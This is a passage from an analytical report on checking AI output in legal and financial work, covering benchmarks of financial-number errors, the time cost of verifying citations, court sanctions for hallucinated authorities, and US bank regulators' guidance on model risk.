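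NumTrace has 540 questions about US company filings and gives three separate verdicts on each number in an agent's report. The value check asks whether the digits and arithmetic match the source. The binding check asks whether the number refers to the company, concept, period, unit and scope that the agent claims. The support check asks whether the cited source is authoritative and backs both. Zhu and colleagues call a number that passes the value check but fails the binding check "right number, wrong account". Its rate among N numbers is

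r = (1/N) Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ)

where Vᵢ is 1 if number i passes the value check, Bᵢ is 1 if it passes the binding check, and each is otherwise 0. In the covenant example, last year's EBITDA of $105 million has V = 1 because the figure is in the annual report. It has B = 0 if the assistant presents it as the past twelve months' EBITDA.

| Agent | Passes value check | Passes binding check | Right number, wrong account | Share of all failing numbers |
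|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 68% |

These agents rarely copied a number wrongly, so a reviewer who only confirmed that each figure appeared in its source would miss most of their errors. The agents did worst on questions about group holdings, like Point72's, where about 91% of numbers passed the value check but fewer than half passed the binding check. In half of the wrong-account errors on these questions, the agent gave one firm's holding as the group's total.

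The definition accounts for part of the result, because it includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without those cases, the shares in the last column fall to 72%, 62% and 54%. The agents also had no tool except a fixed search system, which did not always find the necessary documents. An agent with better search might make fewer of these errors.

Zhu and colleagues found 18 kinds of fault in their scoring software. Correcting these faults raised Claude's pass rate on the binding check from 70.8% to 93.8%, with no change to Claude's answers. A financial analyst then reviewed 360 of the agents' numbers. The analyst's labels imply an overall binding pass rate of 88.0%, close to the software's 90.6%.

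A firm cannot directly run this benchmark on its own work, because the binding check relies on reference answers that the researchers built from 216 written rules. For ordinary accounts, some of the same information could come from XBRL, a system of machine-readable tags that identify the company, concept, period and unit of a reported figure. The agents in the study did not have these tags, and Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the tags would help.

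### Looking for errors in a whole document

A reviewer often receives a finished document without a list of claims to check. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FinED-Bench to test whether models can find errors in such documents. It contains 973 Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors of 15 kinds. Some are general, such as a report dated 30 February. Others require financial knowledge, such as confusing debt with equity. The hardest require reasoning across the document, for instance when the text gives passenger growth of 10.9% and a later table gives 5.7%.

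The researchers also asked two second-year finance students to review 100 of the documents.

| Kind of error | GPT-4o: errors found | GPT-4o: warnings correct | Students: errors found | Students: warnings correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 78.8% | 39.2% | 60.6% | 83.3% |
| Financial knowledge | 52.4% | 43.2% | 44.7% | 85.0% |
| Reasoning | 57.4% | 28.4% | 44.0% | 84.6% |

GPT-4o found more errors but raised many more false alarms. It may have had an advantage, because the researchers also used it to create and filter the errors. The students were not professionals, but their results show how easily a person can miss an error in a long document even when looking for one.

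The models in the main test date from May 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not describe current assistants. GPT-5 did not do much better on a small English version of the test. It found half the errors, and 57% of its warnings were correct. Models did worse on longer documents. The best model's combined score for precision and recall was 59.7% on industry research reports, which are short, and 9.5% on bond prospectuses.

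A separate request to check can still be worthwhile. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) studied tax problems with contradictory facts, as might happen if a client gave two different figures for the same income. The model calculated an answer without mentioning the conflict when asked to solve the problem, but reported the conflict when asked to check the same facts. One extra request is cheap, but this check misses conflicts that depend on exceptions to a rule. Formal solvers can catch some of these, but they cost more.

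### Why omissions are hardest to find

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented case or a misquoted judgment, from errors of omission, such as a missing authority or fact. A reviewer can check the first kind against the source, but nothing in the document reveals an omission. Williams gives the example of filings that ignore decisions of the appeal court whose rulings bind the judge. According to Williams, a reviewer can find omissions only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do, so reviewing the output is not enough even in principle.

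Williams's point is probably too strong. A housing adviser who knows the twelve-month limit on the sale ground would notice that an answer doesn't mention when the tenancy began, without researching the whole question again. A checklist of the exceptions to each ground for eviction would help a less experienced reviewer do the same. But these methods only find omissions that somebody has anticipated. In an unfamiliar area of law, Williams's point holds, and the reviewer would have to redo much of the research.

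### A worked example of verification cost

Verification cost is the time and money needed to check work to the standard that the profession requires. Suppose a lawyer would take four hours to write a legal memo, and an assistant produces a draft in 30 minutes of the lawyer's time. The draft cites 20 authorities, and checking each takes eight minutes. If H is the time to write the memo by hand, D the time to obtain the draft, n the number of authorities and v the time to check one, then

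time saved = H − D − nv = 240 − 30 − (20 × 8) = 50 minutes

Checking the draft takes 2 hours 40 minutes, more than five times as long as obtaining it. The time saving disappears if each check takes more than 10.5 minutes or the draft cites more than 26 authorities.

Now suppose that 5% of the authorities are wrong and that the errors are independent. The chance that the draft contains at least one is

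1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Suppose an assistant's answer cites 20 authorities, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. If the lawyer who reviews it catches 90% of errors, each authority has a 0.5% chance of being wrong and being missed. The chance that at least one error remains after review is then 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%.

The lawyer also has to replace the wrong authorities, on average one of the 20. If finding a substitute takes half an hour, the saving falls to 20 minutes. At an error rate of 10%, using the assistant would take longer than working without it.

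Automated checking could change this calculation. The next table applies Claude Code's results from the citation test to the same memo. The figures are based on the assumptions that Claude Code's false-alarm rate stays the same, that the lawyer always recognises an error the software flags, and that the software and the lawyer miss errors independently.

| Approach | Lawyer's checking time | Chance that an error survives |
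|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 64% |
| Lawyer checks only flagged authorities | About 15 minutes | 31% |
| Lawyer checks all 20 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 10% |
| Software flags errors and lawyer checks all 20 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 4% |

Software at this level is useful alongside a full review but is a poor substitute for it. The 4% is probably optimistic, because a subtly misstated holding is hard for both software and people to notice. These figures exclude authorities that the draft should have cited but omitted.

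How much checking is worthwhile depends on what an error would cost. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, uses an economic model in which people inspect work only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of inspection. Applied to citations, the condition is

p × d × L > v

where p is the chance that an authority is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds the error, and L is the loss if nobody does. With p at 5%, d at 90% and v at eight minutes, checking pays if an undetected error would cost more than about three hours of work. With p at 1%, the threshold is about 15 hours. Cao argues that lawyers continue to check because court sanctions make the loss so large.

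### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that the duty to check may cancel the time that AI saves. Models have no built-in link to factual accuracy, and lawyers cannot see how a model reaches an answer, but they must stand by everything they submit. Yuvaraj concludes that any gain in efficiency increases the need for manual checking, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. He calls this a hypothesis in a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

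In the worked example, the outcome depends heavily on how long each check takes. *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, an Above the Law article by the lawyer Stephen Embry, supports Yuvaraj and describes a ten-hour research task that an assistant completes with 25 citations. Embry estimates that checking them could easily take eight hours, or about 19 minutes each. At that rate, the memo with 20 authorities would take nearly three hours longer with the assistant than without it. Neither the eight-minute figure nor the 19-minute one comes from timing lawyers at work.

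Answers from newer models may need more checks. Liu and colleagues found that these models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. If a better model cited 27 authorities instead of 20, the saving in the example would disappear even if the model made fewer mistakes.

The paradox is weaker where an answer is much easier to check than to produce. A lawyer might spend hours finding the right passage in a 200-page credit agreement and one minute confirming that it contains the limit of 3.75. Recalculating how long a client's savings will last is also quick. Confirming that no relevant case exists is much slower because it requires a new search.

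If the lawyer has to check every authority, a lower error rate reduces only the time spent replacing faulty ones. In the example, a fall from 5% to 1% saves an average of 24 minutes. The saving would be much larger if the lawyer could safely check only a sample, but that requires good evidence of the error rate for the particular task.

The paradox is also much weaker where somebody would have reviewed the work anyway. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply published in a Canadian legal magazine, points out that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports. If a partner would have spent 2 hours 40 minutes checking a junior's memo anyway, replacing the junior's four hours of work with a 30-minute AI draft saves the full three and a half hours. A lawyer working alone benefits less, because they would have read the authorities while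 writing.

Slaw also objects that Yuvaraj has no measurements to show that checking AI research takes longer than checking other research, but its reply gives no timings either. A lawyer commenting on the reply responds that an invented case takes a long time to rule out because the search for it never succeeds. The lawyer also argues that an assistant's omissions are as much of a burden as what it includes.

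People also make errors in the work that an assistant replaces. In a Gartner survey cited by He and colleagues, a third of accountants reported making several errors a week. A fair comparison would measure the time needed to bring human and AI drafts to the same final error rate, but none of these accounts of the paradox does this.

### Trials with law students

Some randomised trials have measured how language models affect the speed and quality of legal work, though not among practising lawyers. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), an early trial, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

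In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two tools from 2024: Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before answering, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students each completed six tasks, such as writing a client email or analysing a complaint, with two done without AI, two with Vincent and two with o1-preview, in a random arrangement.

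Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity on five of the six tasks, by between 50% and 130% where the gains were statistically significant. At constant quality, a 50% gain would shorten a four-hour task to 2 hours 40 minutes, and a 130% gain to about 1 hour 45 minutes. The memo in the worked example takes 3 hours 10 minutes with the assistant, so the trial suggests larger savings than that calculation does.

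Schwarcz and colleagues found that students using Vincent produced no more hallucinations than students working without AI, and that o1-preview improved the depth of students' analysis. These results count against the claim that AI has negligible value for legal work in general, though both tools are now old. The students were also completing test assignments that nobody would rely on in court, so they had less reason than a practising lawyer to check every authority.

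A newer trial with about 100 students and more recent tools found that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Students who used AI in the early stages understood the legal principles no less well afterwards. This eases the worry that relying on AI leaves people less able to judge its output, although it doesn't measure how many errors they would catch.

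### Do reviewers notice the errors?

Over-reliance means accepting output that one should have rejected. There is little direct evidence of how often practising lawyers and financial advisers do this. Williams notes that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how likely a reviewer is to notice the failure.

Evidence from academic publishing suggests that human reviewers can miss invented citations. Cao cites a report that examined 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. At least 50 contained invented citations, although three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. The reviewers could have looked up every reference, but peer reviewers do not normally do so, and they do not face court sanctions as lawyers do. Lawyers should therefore do better, though some have told courts that they did not have time to check AI-generated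 citations.

Polished writing also makes superficial checks less informative. Reviewers can no longer treat clear structure and correct formatting as signs of careful work, because a model produces both in seconds. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) found that most Reddit users who described acting on AI legal advice did not report checking it, and that the form of the advice made it seem credible. These users were members of the public, so the finding may not apply to professionals.

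A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers need checking. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three assistants on 60 cases in Indian contract law, including a rule that had changed. ChatGPT made high-confidence errors in 6.7% of the cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%. Meta AI often applied the old rule, and its stated confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10. In a related survey, 81.6% of respondents knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court could lead to contempt proceedings, but 71.1% had no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

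### Appropriate reliance

Williams borrows the term "appropriate reliance" from research on how people use automated systems. It means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Two rates measure appropriate reliance for a given tool and task: how often the user accepts correct output and how often the user rejects incorrect output.

Assessing a reviewer requires both the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers caught. Suppose an assistant cites 200 authorities and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who accepts everything is right 95% of the time but catches no errors. A reviewer who accepts 171 of the 190 correct authorities and catches nine of the 10 wrong ones is right only 90% of the time but is far more useful. A high acceptance rate is also ambiguous, because it may come from a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer.

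To rely on a tool appropriately, a lawyer needs to know how it performs on the specific task. Good summaries of short documents are weak evidence that a tool can draw sound arguments from long ones, and a tool that works well for one state's law may fail on another's. Williams sets out five options for when checking is expensive. The lawyer can decline the task, do it without the tool, or use the tool only for parts that are easy to verify. The lawyer can also check everything anyway, or check only part and accept the remaining risk.

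A small trial is weak evidence that a firm can safely check less. If a tool gets 5% of authorities wrong, a trial of 20 will contain no errors 36% of the time. A firm would need 59 correct authorities in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, and about 300 to be as confident that it is below 1%. The firm would have to repeat the trial when the model changed.

A written policy cannot replace this evidence. In the US case *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations. Williams attributes this to the policy's failure to specify how much checking this tool and task needed. The lawyer may also simply have ignored the policy.

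A firm could test its reviewers much as researchers test models. It could plant errors in some drafts, delete an exception or a deadline from others, and count how many of each kind the reviewers find.

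## Lawyers' duties and court sanctions for errors made with AI

If a reviewer misses an error and the document goes to court, the lawyer who signed it is responsible. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The rule predates language models and makes no exception for them. Lawyers in England and Wales also have a duty not to mislead the court, whatever software they use.

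### What Formal Opinion 512 asks

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct, which US states adapt into binding ones. Its Formal Opinion 512, published on 29 July 2024, explains how the model rules apply to generative AI. According to UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*, the main duties the opinion covers are competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, candour towards courts, supervision and reasonable fees.

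The duty of competence includes knowing how a tool can fail. Under the opinion, the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (quoted by Vaquill AI, a legal data company, 2026). The opinion sets no minimum, so each firm must decide how much checking is enough. The duty of candour requires lawyers not to make false statements to a court and to correct any they have made. The duty of supervision requires a firm's managers to set clear policies on AI and train their staff.

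The duty of confidentiality applies before the model produces any output. A lawyer who pastes a client's loan agreement into a chatbot may be disclosing it to the chatbot's supplier. The opinion requires lawyers to get the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type.

The opinion also limits fees. According to a summary by Briefpoint, a legal software company, lawyers can bill for time spent using AI but not for more time than they actually spent. In the earlier example of a four-hour memo, a lawyer who charges by the hour couldn't bill for the 50 minutes the assistant saved.

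### Rules on verifying authorities

Some courts have considered rules specifically about AI. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. Several of the thirteen public comments argued that existing rules already required accuracy. The court dropped the proposal and published a reminder instead.

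In *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), the Supreme Court of Florida required anyone who signs a filing, whether or not they used AI, to represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June 2026 and also covers people without lawyers, according to the National Law Review. Walter's *Rules Round-Up* lists reprimand, contempt and striking the document among the possible sanctions. A separate order overrode the AI disclosure rules of Florida's local courts, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026).

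A rule about the authorities a lawyer cites is easier to enforce than one about AI use, because a judge can look up a case but often can't tell what software the lawyer used. The Florida wording is less clear about misused sources, because a real case with the right page number is arguably "accurately cited" even if it does not support the argument. Older duties of candour still cover that error.

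### Four cases

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first prominent US case. Lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief that cited seven cases invented by ChatGPT. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named a real judge as a member of the panel. Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty under the existing rules. He found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, because they avoided learning the truth and then made misleading statements to the court. In a remark that Garner quotes in the ABA Journal, he said that a fake opinion is not "existing law", a phrase from Rule 11.

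The judge attached the text of *Varghese* to his opinion as a warning. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis at first posted the text with working links, some of which led to other invented cases. Both services removed the text within days.

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London considered two cases together. In a housing claim against a London council, a barrister cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or cited false cases deliberately. In the other case, a solicitor relied on research the client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The court held that lawyers must check such research against authoritative sources, even when someone else did it. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings. It also said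 that written guidance was not enough and that the heads of firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to ensure that lawyers follow it.

The Fifth Circuit dealt with subtler errors in February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) identified 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one reply brief. The brief attributed nearly all the quotations to real court decisions. It also said that an earlier decision had reversed a sanctions award, when it had affirmed one. The lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The court searched the free databases she named and found none of the false quotations. When the judges asked directly, she admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs, which they did not believe.

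The court ordered her to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a smaller sanction if she had accepted responsibility. It relied on its general powers to discipline lawyers and prevent abuse of the judicial process, and said lawyers could no longer plead ignorance of the risks of AI.

In April, the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) dealt with a specialist legal product. The court had appointed a lawyer to represent a man appealing his sentence for drug offences. A member of the lawyer's staff uploaded documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. The lawyer worked on the draft for six hours but didn't properly check its citations. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

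All the authorities in question were real, but three quotations were false and the brief misrepresented two decisions. For example, it said the court had reversed a sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. The lawyer admitted the errors promptly and had no disciplinary record in 40 years. The court still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to disciplinary authorities. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

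The Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must check AI output even when it comes from a trusted legal publisher, and cited the study by Magesh and colleagues on hallucinations in legal publishers' AI products. The court also criticised the lawyer for leaving staff to supervise the software's work. It imposed no penalty or duty on Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel.

Similar errors have continued in England. In November 2026 the High Court criticised a senior Crown prosecutor who had cited an invented case. An extract in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) reports that the Guardian understood the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. Lawyers can therefore rely on a language model when they search the internet, even if they don't use a chatbot.

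### What the consequences are

Courts have responded differently to similar errors. The table shows what each lawyer did after the error and the main consequences. Its sources are the two appeals court opinions and, for the other cases, Vaquill's summaries.

| Case | What the lawyer did after the error | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | Made misleading statements | $5,000 penalty |
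| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Noticed the error before the hearing, did not tell the court and blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they supported | $110,204 |
| *Fletcher* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Gave evasive answers | $2,500 |
| *Farris* (Sixth Circuit, 2026) | Admitted the error promptly | No pay, removal from the case, referral for discipline |
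| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Filed a correction without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |

Several of these courts said they would have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had been honest, but the lawyer in *Farris* was honest and was still sanctioned. The court probably gave more weight to the fact that his client faced prison and public money was paying for the defence. The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week and concludes that courts agree on the duty to verify but not on how harshly to punish a failure.

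Responsibility can extend to every lawyer who signs a filing. In a patent case, a Kansas judge sanctioned several lawyers for signing filings with false authorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026). Courts can also sanction lawyers for factual errors. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case in which ChatGPT invented police testimony.

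Courts are usually more lenient with people who represent themselves than with lawyers. Charlotin's database of court decisions includes 28 such cases from two weeks of January 2026, and 16 of them resulted in a warning. But one judge recommended dismissing a claim permanently, and other courts imposed costs or fines. Courts sometimes excuse lawyers too. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer cited a non-existent case that came from Bloomberg Law, and the judge denied sanctions because the error was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

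Malpractice insurance generally covers a client's losses from a lawyer's negligence but not fines and court sanctions, so lawyers usually pay those themselves. Some liability insurers have begun to restrict cover for claims involving AI. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims involving any use of AI, intended for several kinds of liability policy. It isn't clear how many insurers have applied such terms to law firms. A firm whose policy has this exclusion could have to compensate a client itself if a citation invented by AI lost the client's case.

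### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Many of the decisions ended in only a warning rather than a sanction.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. When Vaquill analysed the data on 12 October, 1,492 of the 2,184 entries came from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US entries (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Of the lawyers' entries, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 a payment, with a median of $3,000. The payments include fines and awards of the other side's legal fees.

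Most of the lawyers' entries don't identify the software. Among the 117 that do, about half name ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. This doesn't show that ChatGPT is less reliable than legal products, because more lawyers may use it.

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 in which lawyers' filings contained errors made with AI. Half of the firms involved were solo practices, and another 39.5% had between two and 25 lawyers. Small firms may have less time and fewer people to check citations, but they may also file more of the documents in which courts find these errors, so these percentages alone don't show whether small firms are more error-prone.

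England and Wales have far fewer known cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The count is not limited to false citations. It includes a case in which a police officer had asked Copilot for a "tear-jerking" victim statement. A UK tracker reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October, according to the barrister Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

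### Whether the number is falling

Robert reports that Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and thinks there are few cases overall. In February the Fifth Circuit had written that the problem was "getting worse—not better".

Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 on 29 December 2025. If the quarterly figures use the dates of the decisions, about 230 of the older cases entered the database later. The third quarter has only 86 fewer cases than the first, so late additions could close that gap. The fourth quarter was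 a little over half complete when Robert's article appeared, and at that pace it would total about 200 cases. That would be a much larger fall, but the newest decisions are the most likely to be missing.

Decisions also come months after the filings they discuss (about five months in *Fletcher*), so the decline in decisions during 2026 partly reflects filings from 2025. For US lawyers alone, Vaquill counted 207 entries in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. That is a clear rise, but annual figures can't show whether it has since slowed.

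### Why the database gives no error rate

The number of entries C depends on three quantities:

C = N × e × q

N is the number of court filings prepared with AI, e is the share of those filings that contain a hallucination, and q is the chance that a hallucination leads to an entry. An entry appears only if somebody notices the error, the court discusses it, and Charlotin finds the decision. C is the only one of the four quantities that is known.

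The 1,492 US entries in the database are consistent with hallucination rates that differ by a factor of fifty. If people had prepared one million filings with AI and 10% of those with hallucinations had led to an entry, about 1.5% of the filings would have contained hallucinations. If there were ten million filings and half of those with hallucinations had led to an entry, the rate would be about 0.03%.

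*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented cases of AI hallucinations with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 42,000. This rate includes cases in which nobody used AI and leaves out undetected errors, so it could greatly understate how often AI-assisted filings contain hallucinations.

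Changes in C over time are also hard to interpret. C could fall because models make fewer errors, because the errors have become harder to notice, or because judges no longer think them worth discussing. A shift from invented cases to misused real ones would reduce the number of entries even if total errors stayed the same. But if more lawyers are using AI and courts are equally good at finding errors, a constant number of entries would imply a falling error rate.

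### Whether sanctions deter

Early on, the number of cases kept growing despite sanctions and warnings. Pfefferkorn notes that the database gained dozens of cases after Opinion 512, and US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. Five lawyers in the sample appeared in more than one case. One of them appeared in four cases within 30 days, although some of those filings may have been made before the first reprimand.

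The use of AI probably grew over the same period, and there might have been even more cases without sanctions, so these figures don't show that sanctions have no effect. The recent decline is not evidence of deterrence either, since better models could have caused it. A test of deterrence would compare similar courts with different penalties and count the errors in a random sample of their filings.

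The usual fine is too small to motivate much careful checking. At $300 an hour, the 2 hours 40 minutes of checking in the memo example would cost a lawyer on a fixed fee $800. If a $3,000 fine were the only risk, checking would save money only if skipping it led to a fine more than 27% of the time. The actual chance of a fine is probably much lower for most filings. Suspension, public embarrassment and the loss of a client do lawyers far more harm, so they are more likely to change behaviour.

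Penalties also have little effect on people who don't know about the danger. Pfefferkorn found that many of the lawyers had not understood that AI tools could be inaccurate. People representing themselves account for most of the US entries. They have no licence to lose and often no other affordable help, so a tool that checks citations before filing would probably prevent more of their errors than a larger fine would.

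## What financial regulators require of firms that use language models

Financial regulators set rules on how firms control their models, treat customers and keep records. Most of these rules predate language models and apply whatever software a firm uses. But regulators have said little about how to comply with them when using a language model, and the main US guidance on banks' models now excludes generative AI.

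### Model risk management in US banks

Banks have long used statistical models, for example to estimate how many borrowers will default. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risk that such a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

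The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the main elements of the old guidance. A bank documents what each model is for, how it works and where it is weak. Before first using a model, the bank normally validates it by examining its design and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. If a model predicts that 20 of 1,000 borrowers will default and 40 do, the bank may need to recalibrate or rebuild it. The bank monitors each model for as long as it is in use, because customers and markets change.

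Throughout this process, objective experts should critically analyse the model, a practice called "effective challenge". They need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough influence to get them fixed.

SR 26-2 is less demanding than SR 11-7 in some respects. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the new one lets the timing depend on the model. It also gives more weight to how rigorous a validation is than to which department carries it out. The consultancy Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes the new approach as more explicitly proportional and non-prescriptive. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads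 to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance covers complex quantitative methods that produce numerical estimates. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, such as dividing net debt by EBITDA to check a loan covenant. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them.

That exclusion left a gap in the guidance. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, had complained that supervisors interpreted the earlier guidance on models and vendors inconsistently, and asked them to clarify how it applied to AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) instead announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI. A request for information helps agencies decide whether to act but imposes no new rules (The Financial Express, *US bank regulators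 ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*).

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, US agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, and the term doesn't imply that a system outperforms people. The framework has sixteen components, including testing, vendor risk and auditability. The OCC advises examiners to judge a system by the possible consequences of failure and how much authority the bank has given it. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

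The OCC's supervisory framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A person "in the loop" approves an output before anyone uses it, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and can intervene. The law firm notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own list of questions and documents for examiners.

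### Validating a model that the bank did not build

Suppose a bank wants a general-purpose model from an outside vendor to read loan agreements and find each borrower's debt limit. SR 26-2 doesn't formally cover this use, but its principles are a reasonable starting point, and the OCC framework treats some of them as instructive. The table shows where the principles are hard to apply.

| Step | Difficulty with a vendor's language model | What the bank can do |
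|---|---|---|
| Define the purpose | The same model will also answer questions that nobody at the bank has tested | Restrict the tool to finding debt limits |
| Examine the design | The vendor may not disclose the training data, and access to the parameters would not explain a particular answer | Test the model on the bank's own agreements and compare it with other models |
| Compare outputs with outcomes | A borrower eventually repays or defaults, but no later event reveals whether the model read a clause correctly | Have lawyers find the correct limits in a sample |
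| Monitor performance | The vendor may change or withdraw the model | Fix the version where possible and repeat the tests after each change |
| Challenge the model | The bank's experts can't retrain it | Give them authority to change its instructions, limit its use or switch it off |

SR 26-2 recognises that vendors may withhold code, data and methods. It allows banks to rely on benchmarking where a theoretical examination of the design is impractical, and to use outside parties for validation. Secrecy alone therefore wouldn't prevent a bank from validating a vendor's model.

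Monitoring may be the harder problem, because small tests can miss serious deterioration. If an update raised the error rate from 5% to 10% and the bank tested each version on a separate random sample of 200 agreements, a standard significance test would detect the change only about half the time. Running both versions on the same agreements would usually be more sensitive. The bank would also have to repeat some questions, since a model can change its answer without any update.

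### Duties on advice

A US broker who recommends an investment to an individual must comply with the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation Best Interest. The broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in that customer's best interest, given an investment profile that includes their age, tax status, time horizon and risk tolerance. Investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to serve the client's interests and not put their own first. An older suitability rule from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, still covers some recommendations outside Regulation Best Interest.

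The 60-year-old saver's assistant ignored tax on withdrawals. A broker who recommended a portfolio on that basis would have ignored part of the customer's profile, and couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the assistant.

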